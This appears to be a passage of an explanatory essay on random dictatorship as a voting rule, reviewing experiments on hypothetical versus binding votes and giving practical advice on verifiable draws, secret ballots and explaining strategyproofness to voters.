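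People may also misjudge their chance of deciding. Tyran and Wagner mention an experiment in which what participants would pay for the right to vote was consistent with their caring about outcomes but misjudging that chance. This explanation applies more to majority votes than to random dictatorship, where the organiser can tell the workers that each has a one in nine chance, although some may still ignore it.

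Group size is another problem, because people may care differently about four other people than about 200. In the experiment by Mollerstrom and colleagues, the share who would personally give money to be split among all the poor members fell from 33.4% in small groups to 15.1% in large ones. If a larger group makes people less generous and a smaller chance of deciding makes them more generous, the two effects could cancel out in a vote. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the group the same and changing only the odds of the draw, as Shayo and Harel did.

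Tyran and Wagner see drawbacks in using a random draw to study elections. The draw makes the chance of deciding unusually obvious, and it makes one voter wholly responsible for the outcome, which may encourage ethical choices. But real voters under random dictatorship would face the same conditions, so anyone who plans to use that rule has reason to trust the experiments more.

Carelessness can also look like an expressive motive. Suppose 20% of people would vote for the ethical option if they were sure to decide. If a third of all voters stop thinking when their chance of deciding becomes very small, and pick one of two options at random, the ethical share rises to 30%, even though nobody gets any satisfaction from voting that way. An experiment with only two options can't distinguish these careless voters from people who like voting for the ethical option. Shayo and Harel therefore added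 a third option, which gave the voter the same money as one of the others but left the rest of the group with less, so that only a careless or spiteful voter would choose it.

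## Do binding votes differ from hypothetical ones?

A hypothetical vote is much easier to run than a binding one because the organiser only has to ask what people would choose, without paying for the result or explaining a random draw. For a researcher, random dictatorship is worth the extra trouble only if binding votes produce different answers that are closer to what voters really want. The rule gives each of n voters only a one-in-n chance of deciding, so that chance must be enough to change their answers.

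### The comparison planned at Google

Peng and colleagues designed a study that would have compared binding and hypothetical votes among workers choosing their own bonus scheme. In machine learning, engineers who want a system to treat people fairly often start from a mathematical definition of fairness, but the people affected may not want what it requires. Peng and colleagues proposed asking them, beginning with the workers who label the data. They doubted that a simple survey would be enough, because what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose.

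The paper uses fair pay as a model for fair algorithms. When workers belong to two groups, such as older and younger people, one standard of fairness is that pay doesn't depend on group among workers who do the same work. Another is that the amount of work doesn't depend on group among workers with the same pay. Peng and colleagues adapt a theorem about algorithms to argue that a pay scheme can't meet both standards if it relies on an imperfect measure of work and the groups differ in their work or pay, so somebody has to choose between them. Richard Darlington, who in 1971 described a similar conflict in university admissions, suggested polling people about the trade-offs they would accept, and the vote on bonuses follows that suggestion.

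The plan was to divide the workers into four groups of 250, two for the hypothetical vote and two for the binding one. Within each pair, one group would see only the rules of each bonus scheme, while the other would also see figures such as the lowest, highest and average payment. Everyone would do the transcription first, so they would vote on pay for work they had already done.

Peng and colleagues hoped to predict actual votes from hypothetical ones. They would first fit a regression, a statistical rule linking hypothetical votes to actual votes, using only the less informed workers. They would then apply it to the better informed workers' hypothetical votes and compare the predictions with that group's actual votes. If this worked, an organiser could run a cheap survey and use the regression to correct the answers. But no worker votes both ways, so the regression can only compare groups,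 for example by the share of each group that prefers one scheme to another. With a dozen pairs of schemes, it would be based on only a dozen such comparisons.

The paper also describes the hypothetical group inconsistently. According to the main text, Group A's votes would set the actual bonus, but the table of treatments labels the same group hypothetical. Perhaps the organisers meant to use these votes without telling the workers, in which case the workers would still see them as hypothetical. If the workers did know, every vote in the study would be binding, with no hypothetical votes for comparison. Google's page for the paper by Peng and colleagues lists only the workshop version, and no report of results seems to have followed.

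### Do the answers change?

Economists have studied this question mostly by asking people what they would pay for things with no market price, such as a cleaner river. They call the difference between hypothetical answers and answers with real consequences "hypothetical bias."

Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, tested whether binding votes differ from hypothetical ones. They asked people at a sports card show in Arizona to vote on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from a 1996 baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke a world record. The proposal needed a majority to pass. In some groups a proposal that passed was sure to take effect, in others a die roll would decide whether it did, and in one the vote was purely hypothetical.

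| Chance that a successful vote takes effect | Voted yes | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.8% | 96 |
| 80% | 41.3% | 46 |
| 50% | 48.1% | 52 |
| 20% | 44.0% | 50 |
| 0% (hypothetical) | 60.3% | 58 |

Support was about 15 percentage points higher in the hypothetical vote than in the other votes combined. Because so few people voted hypothetically, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points, so the experiment is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, later reported voting results that also agreed with their theory.

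Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, used a rule much closer to random dictatorship. They asked 220 people in Quebec to vote yes or no on each of 12 projects to plant trees on farmland, which would cost each person between 10 and 75 Canadian dollars per project. In the basic version, the organisers rolled a die to pick one project and carried it out with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. A project with 60% support had a 60% chance of going ahead, in which case everyone paid. Drawing one voter at random and following that person's vote would give the same odds.

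A second group voted under an equivalent rule, in which each vote added a poker chip to a bag and the organisers drew one. A third group knew that their votes could lead to a real project, but not how. The fourth group's votes had no direct effect, although participants knew that a government agency would see the results.

Vossler and colleagues used the votes to estimate what people would pay. For three rows of trees along 600 metres of road, the average was about C$45 in the basic version and about C$60, or 32% more, in the group whose votes had no direct effect. The estimates for the three groups with binding votes were statistically similar.

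People also seem more generous when no money is actually paid. In a dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who has no say. Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2018), in *Shall we pay all?*, ran the game in France with €10 to split and 40 people deciding under each form of payment.

| | Everyone's decision counts | One decision in ten counts | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
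| Average gift | €2.70 | €2.60 | €3.70 |
| Gave nothing | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Gave half | 28% | 28% | 48% |

The hypothetical sessions took place in 2017, three years after most of the others, so some of the difference may come from having different participants. But as in the experiments on ticket stubs and trees, people were more willing to give up money when they wouldn't really lose it.

The gap is smaller or absent in some other tasks. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020) had people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Hypothetical choices matched paid ones on average, both among 120 students in Spain and among 721 people in Nigeria. In Nigeria, the hypothetical choices over longer delays were more erratic, so a researcher would need a sample almost 50% larger to get equally precise results.

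Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, also found no difference, in a study on a subject close to that of the Google plan. They asked 1,602 American adults to divide monthly earnings between pairs of people, who were described by details such as age, education and working hours. For half the respondents, all the people were hypothetical. The other half knew that one person was real and that one randomly chosen respondent's decision would set that person's pay for a month, between $500 and $5,700. On the five questions that everyone answered, the average share given to each person differed by at most 1.1 percentage points between the two halves, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

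The results are probably mixed because hypothetical answers are least reliable when an admirable or attractive choice would cost the respondent money. Hufe and Weishaar's respondents were dividing other people's pay, so being fair cost them nothing in either version. This explanation would also fit the time experiments, where both options paid the participant. It remains a guess, because these studies differ in many other ways. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) also describe the findings from choice experiments as variable in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, but they conclude from the evidence as a whole that the bias is real.

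If the guess is right, it matters whether the bonus vote is binding or hypothetical. A fast worker who would lose $5 under the flat bonus (F) might support it in a survey but choose the piece rate (P) when the vote could count. The workers in the Google study would have known roughly how much they had transcribed, and so which schemes suited them.

### Is the change towards the truth?

Answers that change when a vote is binding are not necessarily more honest. The theory that Carson and colleagues tested makes no prediction about hypothetical votes, because a voter whose answer has no effect gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. When the vote can take effect, honesty is a dominant strategy in a yes-or-no majority vote. That is a good theoretical reason to trust the 46% more than the 60%, but nobody had a separate measure of what the ticket stub was worth to each voter to check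 it against.

Carelessness is unlikely to fully explain the gap. If some hypothetical voters had answered at random, they would have moved support from 46% towards 50%, but not beyond it. Something else probably made people more likely to say yes, unless the small sample happened to contain unusually keen collectors.

Carson and colleagues also showed that a binding vote can misrepresent how much people value something. In two further groups, a successful vote guaranteed everyone a ticket stub, and a die determined whether they had to pay for it. When the chance of having to pay $10 was 20%, 71% voted yes. The average cost was then only $2, so someone who valued the stub at $5 had good reason to vote for it. When the chance of having to pay was 80%, 58% voted yes. An organiser who wanted to know how many people thought the stub was worth $10 would have learned at least as much from the hypothetical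 vote. The advantage of random dictatorship is therefore its combination of real consequences with no reward for lying.

In the tree experiment, hypothetical votes seemed to be closer to binding ones when people believed their answers mattered. After the vote, Vossler and colleagues asked participants how far they thought the authorities would take their choices into account, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). In the group whose votes had no direct effect, the estimates imply that people who answered 1 would pay about 12 cents for each extra metre of trees, while people who answered 4 (moderately) would pay about 5.5 cents, compared with about 4 cents in the basic binding version. Among people who expected at least a moderate influence, the values were statistically indistinguishable from those in the binding votes.

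This suggests that a survey can produce realistic answers if people expect someone to act on them. But only 30 of the 55 people in that group expected at least a moderate influence, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. The organisers also did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who trust the authorities to listen may differ from the others in how much they would pay for trees.

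Some voters considered how others might vote, although the rules gave them no reason to. In the basic version, 7 of 58 participants said this had affected at least one of their votes. So did 7 of 55 in the poker chip version and 13 of the 52 who didn't know the rule. Some of them may have meant that they cared about what others wanted, which would not make their votes dishonest. Leaving out the participants who seemed to have voted strategically did not change the main results.

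As with expressive votes, which answer counts as the truth depends on what the researcher wants to know. The paid version of the dictator game better predicts what people will do with their money, but the hypothetical version may better show what they think they should do, because giving half costs them nothing. Chen and Schonger's *Social Preferences or Sacred Values?* proposes detecting people who care about the decision itself, and not only its results, by varying the chance that the decision has consequences.

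This matters for the Google study, which tried to measure views about fairness but gave workers a personal stake in the result. A fast worker may believe that F is the fairest scheme and still vote for P when the vote can count. An engineer who wants to know what people think is fair would do better to ask people with nothing to gain, as Hufe and Weishaar did.

### Is a one-in-n chance enough?

In theory, any chance above zero that a vote will affect the outcome gives voters a reason to be honest. The ticket stub results fit this prediction, because support was about the same whether a successful vote had a 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% chance of taking effect. Each individual's chance of deciding the outcome was smaller. If 50 people voted together and the others were equally likely to vote either way, one person had about an 11% chance of settling the majority vote. When the vote had a 20% chance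 of taking effect, this fell to about 2%, the same chance a voter has under random dictatorship in a group of about 45. However, each of these groups had around 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point difference in support.

The tree experiment is the best evidence on votes with a smaller chance of deciding the outcome. The basic version had 58 people in two sessions, or about 29 per session, and 12 projects, so each answer had roughly a 1 in 350 chance of being decisive. Voting yes to a C$50 project therefore cost a person only about 14 cents on average. Yet people expressed values about C$15 lower than in the version without direct effects, where a yes vote cost nothing. As in the experiments on expressive voting, many people seem to have ignored the odds and voted as if their vote would count.

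But the binding sessions also differed in that everyone in them might have had to pay for a project, whichever way they voted. The prospect of a real bill may have made people more careful about money even if they never thought about their own chance of deciding. To separate these explanations, an organiser would need another group whose members might have to pay but whose votes could not count.

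Experiments that pay only some participants test the effect of the odds more simply. In the French dictator game, people gave almost the same amount when one decision in ten counted as when every decision did. The two groups passed a formal test of similarity, although with 40 givers in each, a true difference of as much as 90 cents would be hard to rule out. As with a vote, lower odds shrink the expected cost and benefit of giving in the same proportion, so someone who cares only about the outcome has no reason to change their gift. Clot and colleagues instead present the result as a challenge to standard predictions, reasoning that a one-in-ten chance of €10 is worth only €1.

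Other studies had similar results. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Umer (2023) of laboratory dictator games with students, which implies that people behave similarly whether all or only some of them are paid. In *Testing the effectiveness of lottery incentives in online experiments*, Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis (2024) had people bid for a steak that some of them would actually buy. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* reports that bids were no different when one in ten or one in a hundred counted than when all of them did. In *Pay a lot to a few instead of a bit to all!*, Mitani and Hanaki (2025) varied the amount of money and the chance of payment among more than 1,300 people in Japan. How much people donated depended mainly on the amount, even when the donation was hypothetical.

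The time experiment in Nigeria is an exception. When everyone was paid, participants made an average of 1.4 patient choices out of ten over the longer delay. That average was about 0.55 higher when only one person in ten was paid and about 0.37 higher when the choices were hypothetical. Only the larger increase is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the two are close. Brañas-Garza and colleagues' conclusion that paying a fraction of participants is a worse substitute for full payment than paying nobody therefore seems too strong. In the smaller Spanish sample, people whose payment was uncertain were, if anything, less patient.

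All of these are individual choices, in which a participant who isn't selected neither pays nor receives anything under the task. A voter who isn't drawn still lives with the scheme someone else chose. That difference could make people take a vote more seriously than a decision that will probably have no effect, or less seriously, because the outcome seems to be in other people's hands. We can't tell which from the payment experiments.

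They also provide little evidence about chances far below one in a hundred. Hufe and Weishaar used much smaller chances. About 800 respondents knew that one of their decisions could set the real person's pay, and each made at least five decisions. A respondent who considered every question equally likely to involve the real person had at most about a 1 in 4,000 chance that a given answer would count. Choosing to give that person an extra $5,200 would therefore have raised their expected pay by only about $1.30. The lack of a difference could mean that hypothetical answers about fairness are already accurate, or that the chance was too small to change anyone's answers. Respondents spent no more time on the questions when a real person's pay was at stake, which fits either explanation.

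The Google study would have had the same problem. If the organisers had carried out one vote from 500 workers who each compared ten pairs of schemes, each answer would have had a 1 in 5,000 chance of counting, and a worker with $5 at stake would have lost a tenth of a cent on average by answering falsely. With 500 workers casting binding votes and another 500 casting hypothetical ones, the study could have detected a gap as large as the one in the ticket stub vote. But if the two sets of votes had matched, Peng and colleagues could not have told whether the surveys were reliable or the incentive was too weak. A third set of workers, voting in small groups where each vote had a much higher chance of deciding the outcome, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

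## How should a vote of this kind be run?

An organiser should use random dictatorship only if honest answers matter more than the quality of the decision. It is a poor choice if the nine workers need a good bonus scheme, because the draw has only a 2/9 chance of picking the flat bonus (F), the compromise that suited them best in the earlier example. A poor pick matters much less to a researcher who wants to know how many workers favour each scheme.

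Hoffmann and Renes (2016), in *Flip a coin or vote*, used the draw to study which decision rules people prefer. Groups of three had to decide whether to carry out a project that could make money for some members and lose it for others. In each round, everyone first chose between two ways of deciding, such as a majority vote or a coin toss. The computer then drew one member, and the group used the rule that member had chosen. Hoffmann and Renes describe the draw as neither optimal nor realistic, but they used it because it gave people no reason to hide which rule they preferred.

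Majority voting is also strategyproof when there are only two options, but here it could have left some people with no reason to care how they answered. Suppose one member of a group of three would lose money from a project, and each member must choose between a majority vote on the project and a rule that blocks it. The other two choose the vote if they would gain and the block if they would lose. If the group picked its rule by majority, the first member's choice would matter only when the other two disagreed. One of them would then gain from the project and the other would lose, so a vote on the project would defeat it anyway. Under the draw, the first member's choice also matters when both of the others would gain and could outvote this member on the project, so this member has a clear reason to choose the block.

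People who didn't yet know what the project was worth to them tended to choose the rule with the higher expected total payoff. Once they learned that they would lose money, they chose to block the project whenever they could. When the alternative was a coin toss, both those who would gain and those who would lose preferred a rule that gave them some influence. Hoffmann and Renes could see this pattern because they recorded everyone's choice, including those the computer didn't carry out. Each choice had a one in three chance of counting, so the experiment is weaker evidence about groups in which that chance is tiny.

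### The options and the ballot

Before anyone votes, the organiser should remove any option they would refuse to carry out. If voters expect the organiser to reject a scheme and draw again, its supporters have a reason to vote for a different one, as in the earlier example of a manager who puts back ballots.

If the options are few and clearly different, the ballot should ask for a single favourite, because the rule then takes one sentence to explain. If many voters are likely to have ties, the organiser should ask for a ranking that allows ties and use random serial dictatorship. Otherwise, a voter who likes two options equally may pick the one that is worse for everybody else.

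A researcher who needs to know people's second choices should instead ask each voter to choose between pairs of options, then draw one pair and one voter at random and carry out that voter's choice from the pair.

### Asking before or after the draw

A researcher who wants everyone's honest answers should collect the ballots before the draw. A group that only needs a decision can instead draw one worker before collecting any ballots, which makes honesty obviously dominant.

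Few voting rules are this simple. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that even a majority vote between two options fails the test. A voter can vote for the piece rate (P) and get F, or vote for F and get P, depending on how the others vote.

If the workers know in advance that the one drawn will make a fresh choice after the ballots are collected, their original ballots have no consequences, and the researcher has in effect run a hypothetical survey.

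### Making the draw credible

Voters can't tell from a single result whether the draw was fair. If the manager wants the top prize (T) and T wins, that is weak evidence of rigging, because T would win a fair draw one time in three. *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin* (Walsh, 2023) lists this among the main problems with rules that use chance. Walsh helped update an international system for matching donated organs with patients. In an earlier scandal, German doctors falsified records to move patients up the waiting list, and donations fell by about 30% the next year. The new system had to avoid chance so that auditors could check it.

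Voters therefore need to be able to check the procedure. Nine workers in one room can watch identical folded ballots go into a drum and choose a colleague to pull one out. For a larger or online vote, the organiser can use a public random number that doesn't exist until voting has closed:

1. Before the vote, announce the closing time, the source of the random number and the formula for turning it into a ballot number.
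2. After the vote closes, remove the names, shuffle the ballots, number them from zero and publish the list.
3. When the random number appears, divide it by the number of ballots. The remainder is the number of the winning ballot.

Anyone can then repeat the calculation. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) sets out a publicly checkable method for choosing committee members at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. An organiser could get the random number from a free service run by NIST, the US standards agency, and the University of Colorado Boulder. The service broadcasts random numbers generated from quantum entanglement, and NIST suggests using them for public lotteries and jury selection.

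The formula can give some ballots a better chance than others. If the random number runs from 0 to 99 and there are nine ballots, ballot zero has a 12% chance and the rest have 11% each, because 12 of the 100 numbers leave a remainder of zero and only 11 leave each of the others. The organiser can fix this by announcing that a 99 will be ignored, or by using a much longer number. A public number doesn't prevent the organiser from replacing ballots before publishing the list, so someone the voters trust should watch the count.

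The voters can also create the random number themselves. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) describes a method in which each party picks a secret number and publishes a coded version that locks it in. The parties then reveal their numbers and add them up, and the remainder after dividing the total decides the draw. As long as one party picks at random, every result is equally likely, even if all the others work together.

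Voters need to lock in their numbers before anyone announces one. *PureLottery* (2024) points out that otherwise the last person to announce a number could choose the total. Even then, the last person to reveal their number can work out the result first and refuse to continue if they dislike it. Nine workers can avoid this by handing over their numbers in sealed envelopes, which the organiser opens all at once.

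### Replacing the draw with a game

Walsh proposes replacing the draw with this kind of arithmetic. Each of the nine workers writes down a favourite scheme and a whole number from 0 to 8. The organiser adds up the numbers and divides by nine, a calculation anybody can check. A remainder of 0 makes worker 1 the dictator, a remainder of 1 makes it worker 2, and so on.

However, this rule is not strategyproof. Suppose worker 4 learns that the other eight numbers add up to 20. Worker 4 can then write 1 to make the total 21, which leaves a remainder of 3 and makes worker 4 the dictator. The best number depends on what the others write, so no number is a dominant strategy.

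Walsh shows that the rule still has an equilibrium in which everyone names their real favourite and at least two workers pick their numbers at random. Nobody can gain by changing their own ballot, because the sum still includes at least one random number, which makes every remainder equally likely. Naming a false favourite never helps, since the scheme a worker names matters only if the sum selects that worker, so workers can manipulate the vote only through their numbers.

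The equilibrium depends on people choosing numbers at random. Walsh cites evidence that people playing rock-paper-scissors can be as unpredictable as a computer, but this may not apply to choosing a single number for a vote. A worker who doubts that the others are choosing at random can protect the whole group by shuffling nine numbered cards and drawing one.

The game also reveals who the dictator was, and so how that person voted. The organiser could instead shuffle and number the ballots, keep them hidden until every worker has submitted a number, and use the sum of those numbers to pick a ballot, so nobody would know which total to aim for. The result would be random if either the shuffle or at least one worker's number was random, and honesty would again be a dominant strategy if the shuffle was fair. This seems most useful for a group that trusts neither its organiser nor an outside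 source of random numbers.

### Vote buying and pressure

Votes are cheap to buy under random dictatorship if the buyer can see the ballots. Suppose every voter would be $5 better off under P than under F, and a manager wants F. In a group of n voters, writing F instead of P costs a voter $5/n on average, so with nine voters the manager has to offer each one about 56 cents, or about $5 in total. With 900 voters, the price falls to about 0.6 cents each, and the total is still about $5. If everyone sells, F is certain to win and each voter loses $5. The manager can also gain without buying a majority, because each ballot bought adds 1/n to F's chance of winning.

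Secret ballots make buying votes much more expensive. A voter can take the money and write P anyway, so the manager can only offer payments that depend on which scheme wins. To change a vote, the manager must promise that voter more than $5 if F wins. To make F certain, the manager must promise this to everyone.

| What the buyer can see | Total cost with 9 voters | Total cost with 900 voters |
|---|---|---|
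| Every ballot | $5 | $5 |
| Only the winning scheme | $45 | $4,500 |
| The winning scheme and the name of the drawn voter | $5 | $5 |

The last row shows why the organiser shouldn't announce whose ballot won. If the name is public, the manager can promise just over $5 to whoever the organiser draws, provided that F wins. The outcome is whatever that person wrote, so it proves how they voted. Removing the names and shuffling the ballots solves this, because then even the organiser doesn't know whose ballot won.

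Drawing one worker first and asking only that person has the same drawback, because the worker knows that they decided, and anyone who learns their name knows what they chose. The organiser should keep the name private and ask for an answer immediately, before anyone can make the worker an offer.

Threats work the same way as bribes, so a manager who can see the ballots needs only a small penalty to change a vote. The figures in the table assume voters care only about money. Some would refuse a bribe on principle, while others would give in to a boss who made no explicit threat.

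Publishing full rankings can also weaken secrecy. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a vote buyer could ask a voter to put the lower choices in an unusual order and then look for that order in the published rankings. Publishing only first choices avoids this.

### Explaining why honesty pays

Even with a fair draw and secret ballots, some voters won't see that honesty is best. In Li's experiment, about three in ten ranked lists contained errors. A better description of the rule may help. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) tested one for a voting rule in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*.

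In one experiment, 200 Americans voted for a number from 1 to 5 in groups of three, where the median vote won and a computer chose the other two votes at random. Each participant had an ideal number and earned less the further the winner was from it. Half read the usual description, that the middle vote wins. The others read a "menu" description, which said that the other two votes and all the numbers between them were available, and that the participant would get the available number closest to their own vote. Both describe the same rule, but the second makes it clearer that a person's vote only selects from the available numbers and can't change them.

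Participants voted for their ideal number 80% of the time with the menu description, compared with 70% with the usual one. The share who did so in all ten rounds rose from 26% to 52%. But the menu description was harder to follow. With it, 68 of 100 people answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt, compared with 88 of 100 with the usual description. Those 68 voted for their ideal number 87% of the time, while the other 32 did so 65% of the time. A similar change to the description of an auction made no difference to how often people bid honestly.

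Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, ran a larger experiment with 542 people. It used deferred acceptance, a method for matching students with schools in which ranking honestly is a dominant strategy for the students. Each participant read one of five descriptions and then, alongside three computerised players, ranked four money prizes. Participants later took a test of whether they understood that honesty was best.

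| Description | Average test score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Full procedure, usual version | 56% | 56% |
| Full procedure, menu version | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategyproofness | 62% | 53% |
| Short menu version, without the procedure | 71% | 59% |

Three-quarters of those who learned the usual procedure could work out its result correctly on the first attempt, but they scored almost the same on the test of understanding as people who had learned nothing about it. The short menu version improved understanding far more than it improved behaviour. People who scored above about 75–80% on the test typically gave honest rankings 80% to 100% of the time, while those with lower scores did so about half the time. This doesn't prove that understanding made them honest, because people who do well on such tests may differ in other ways.

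For random dictatorship, a short menu description might read: "We will pick one ballot at random, and what you write can't change which one we pick. If we pick yours, everyone gets the scheme you named. Otherwise, your ballot has no effect." The ordinary description of the rule is already close to this, so a menu description may help less here than for median voting.

The organiser could add a table with one row for each of the nine ballots that could be drawn, and two columns showing the result if the worker writes P and if they write F. The columns would differ in only one row. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, argues that people find a dominant strategy more easily when they compare similar choices, because they can ignore the cases where both lead to the same result. Zhang cites an experiment in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising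 price clock determine the winner. The clock didn't change the incentives, but it removed about half of the gap in honest bidding between a sealed-bid auction and a live one. People may also have learned from watching the results, so the effect of the comparison itself is uncertain.

### A test with more workers

An organiser could test the whole procedure with 3,600 online workers in groups of nine. Each group would do the same short task and receive a bonus under P, F or T, and only a worker's chance of deciding would vary.

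| Type of voter | Chance of deciding | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0 | 2,400 |
| One in nine | 1/9 | 900 |
| Certain to decide | 1 | 300 |

In 300 of the groups, the organiser would pick one worker before the vote and tell everyone privately whether their own vote would decide. The other eight would vote knowing that their answers had no effect. The remaining 100 groups would use random dictatorship. Everyone would live with their group's scheme, so workers whose votes had no effect would have as much at stake as the others. Every group would have nine workers, so differences in group size could not affect how generous people feel.

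If about 30% of voters chose F, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of nine percentage points between the one-in-nine voters and those certain to decide, and the same chance of detecting a five-point gap between the one-in-nine and hypothetical voters. If the one-in-nine voters matched those certain to decide, and both differed from the hypothetical voters, that would be good evidence that the draw works. If they instead matched the hypothetical voters, a 1/9 chance would seem too small to change people's answers. If all three matched, a survey would probably be enough for this question.

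The organiser should also include a vote with a known right answer. Before the bonus vote, each worker could vote for red, blue or green after learning privately which colour would pay them $5, which $4 and which nothing. These amounts would be matched to colours at random for each worker. Nobody would know what the colours paid the others, so they couldn't vote for a colour to help a colleague. Wrong answers would mostly reflect confusion, carelessness or a liking for a colour. The organiser should act on the results of both votes, because acting on only one, chosen at random, would halve every voter's chance of deciding each outcome.

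The comprehension check should cover consequences as well as the procedure. One question could be whether a worker who likes P best could ever get a better result by writing F. In the 2024 experiment, Gonczarowski and colleagues found that practical questions like this predicted behaviour much better than abstract ones. The organiser should ask these questions after people have voted, so that they don't prompt anyone to change their vote.

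The main results should include people who fail the check. In the median-voting experiment, 11 people dropped out while learning the menu description and five while learning the usual one. Removing those who struggle could therefore make a difficult description look better than it is. The organiser can separately report the results for those who passed, along with how many people dropped out of each part of the test.

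Finally, the organiser should publish each scheme's total votes from each type of voter, and the schemes that the 100 draws selected. A single draw reveals one worker's vote and little about the other eight. Over 100 draws, each scheme should win roughly in proportion to its votes, so readers could check the draws for signs of bias.
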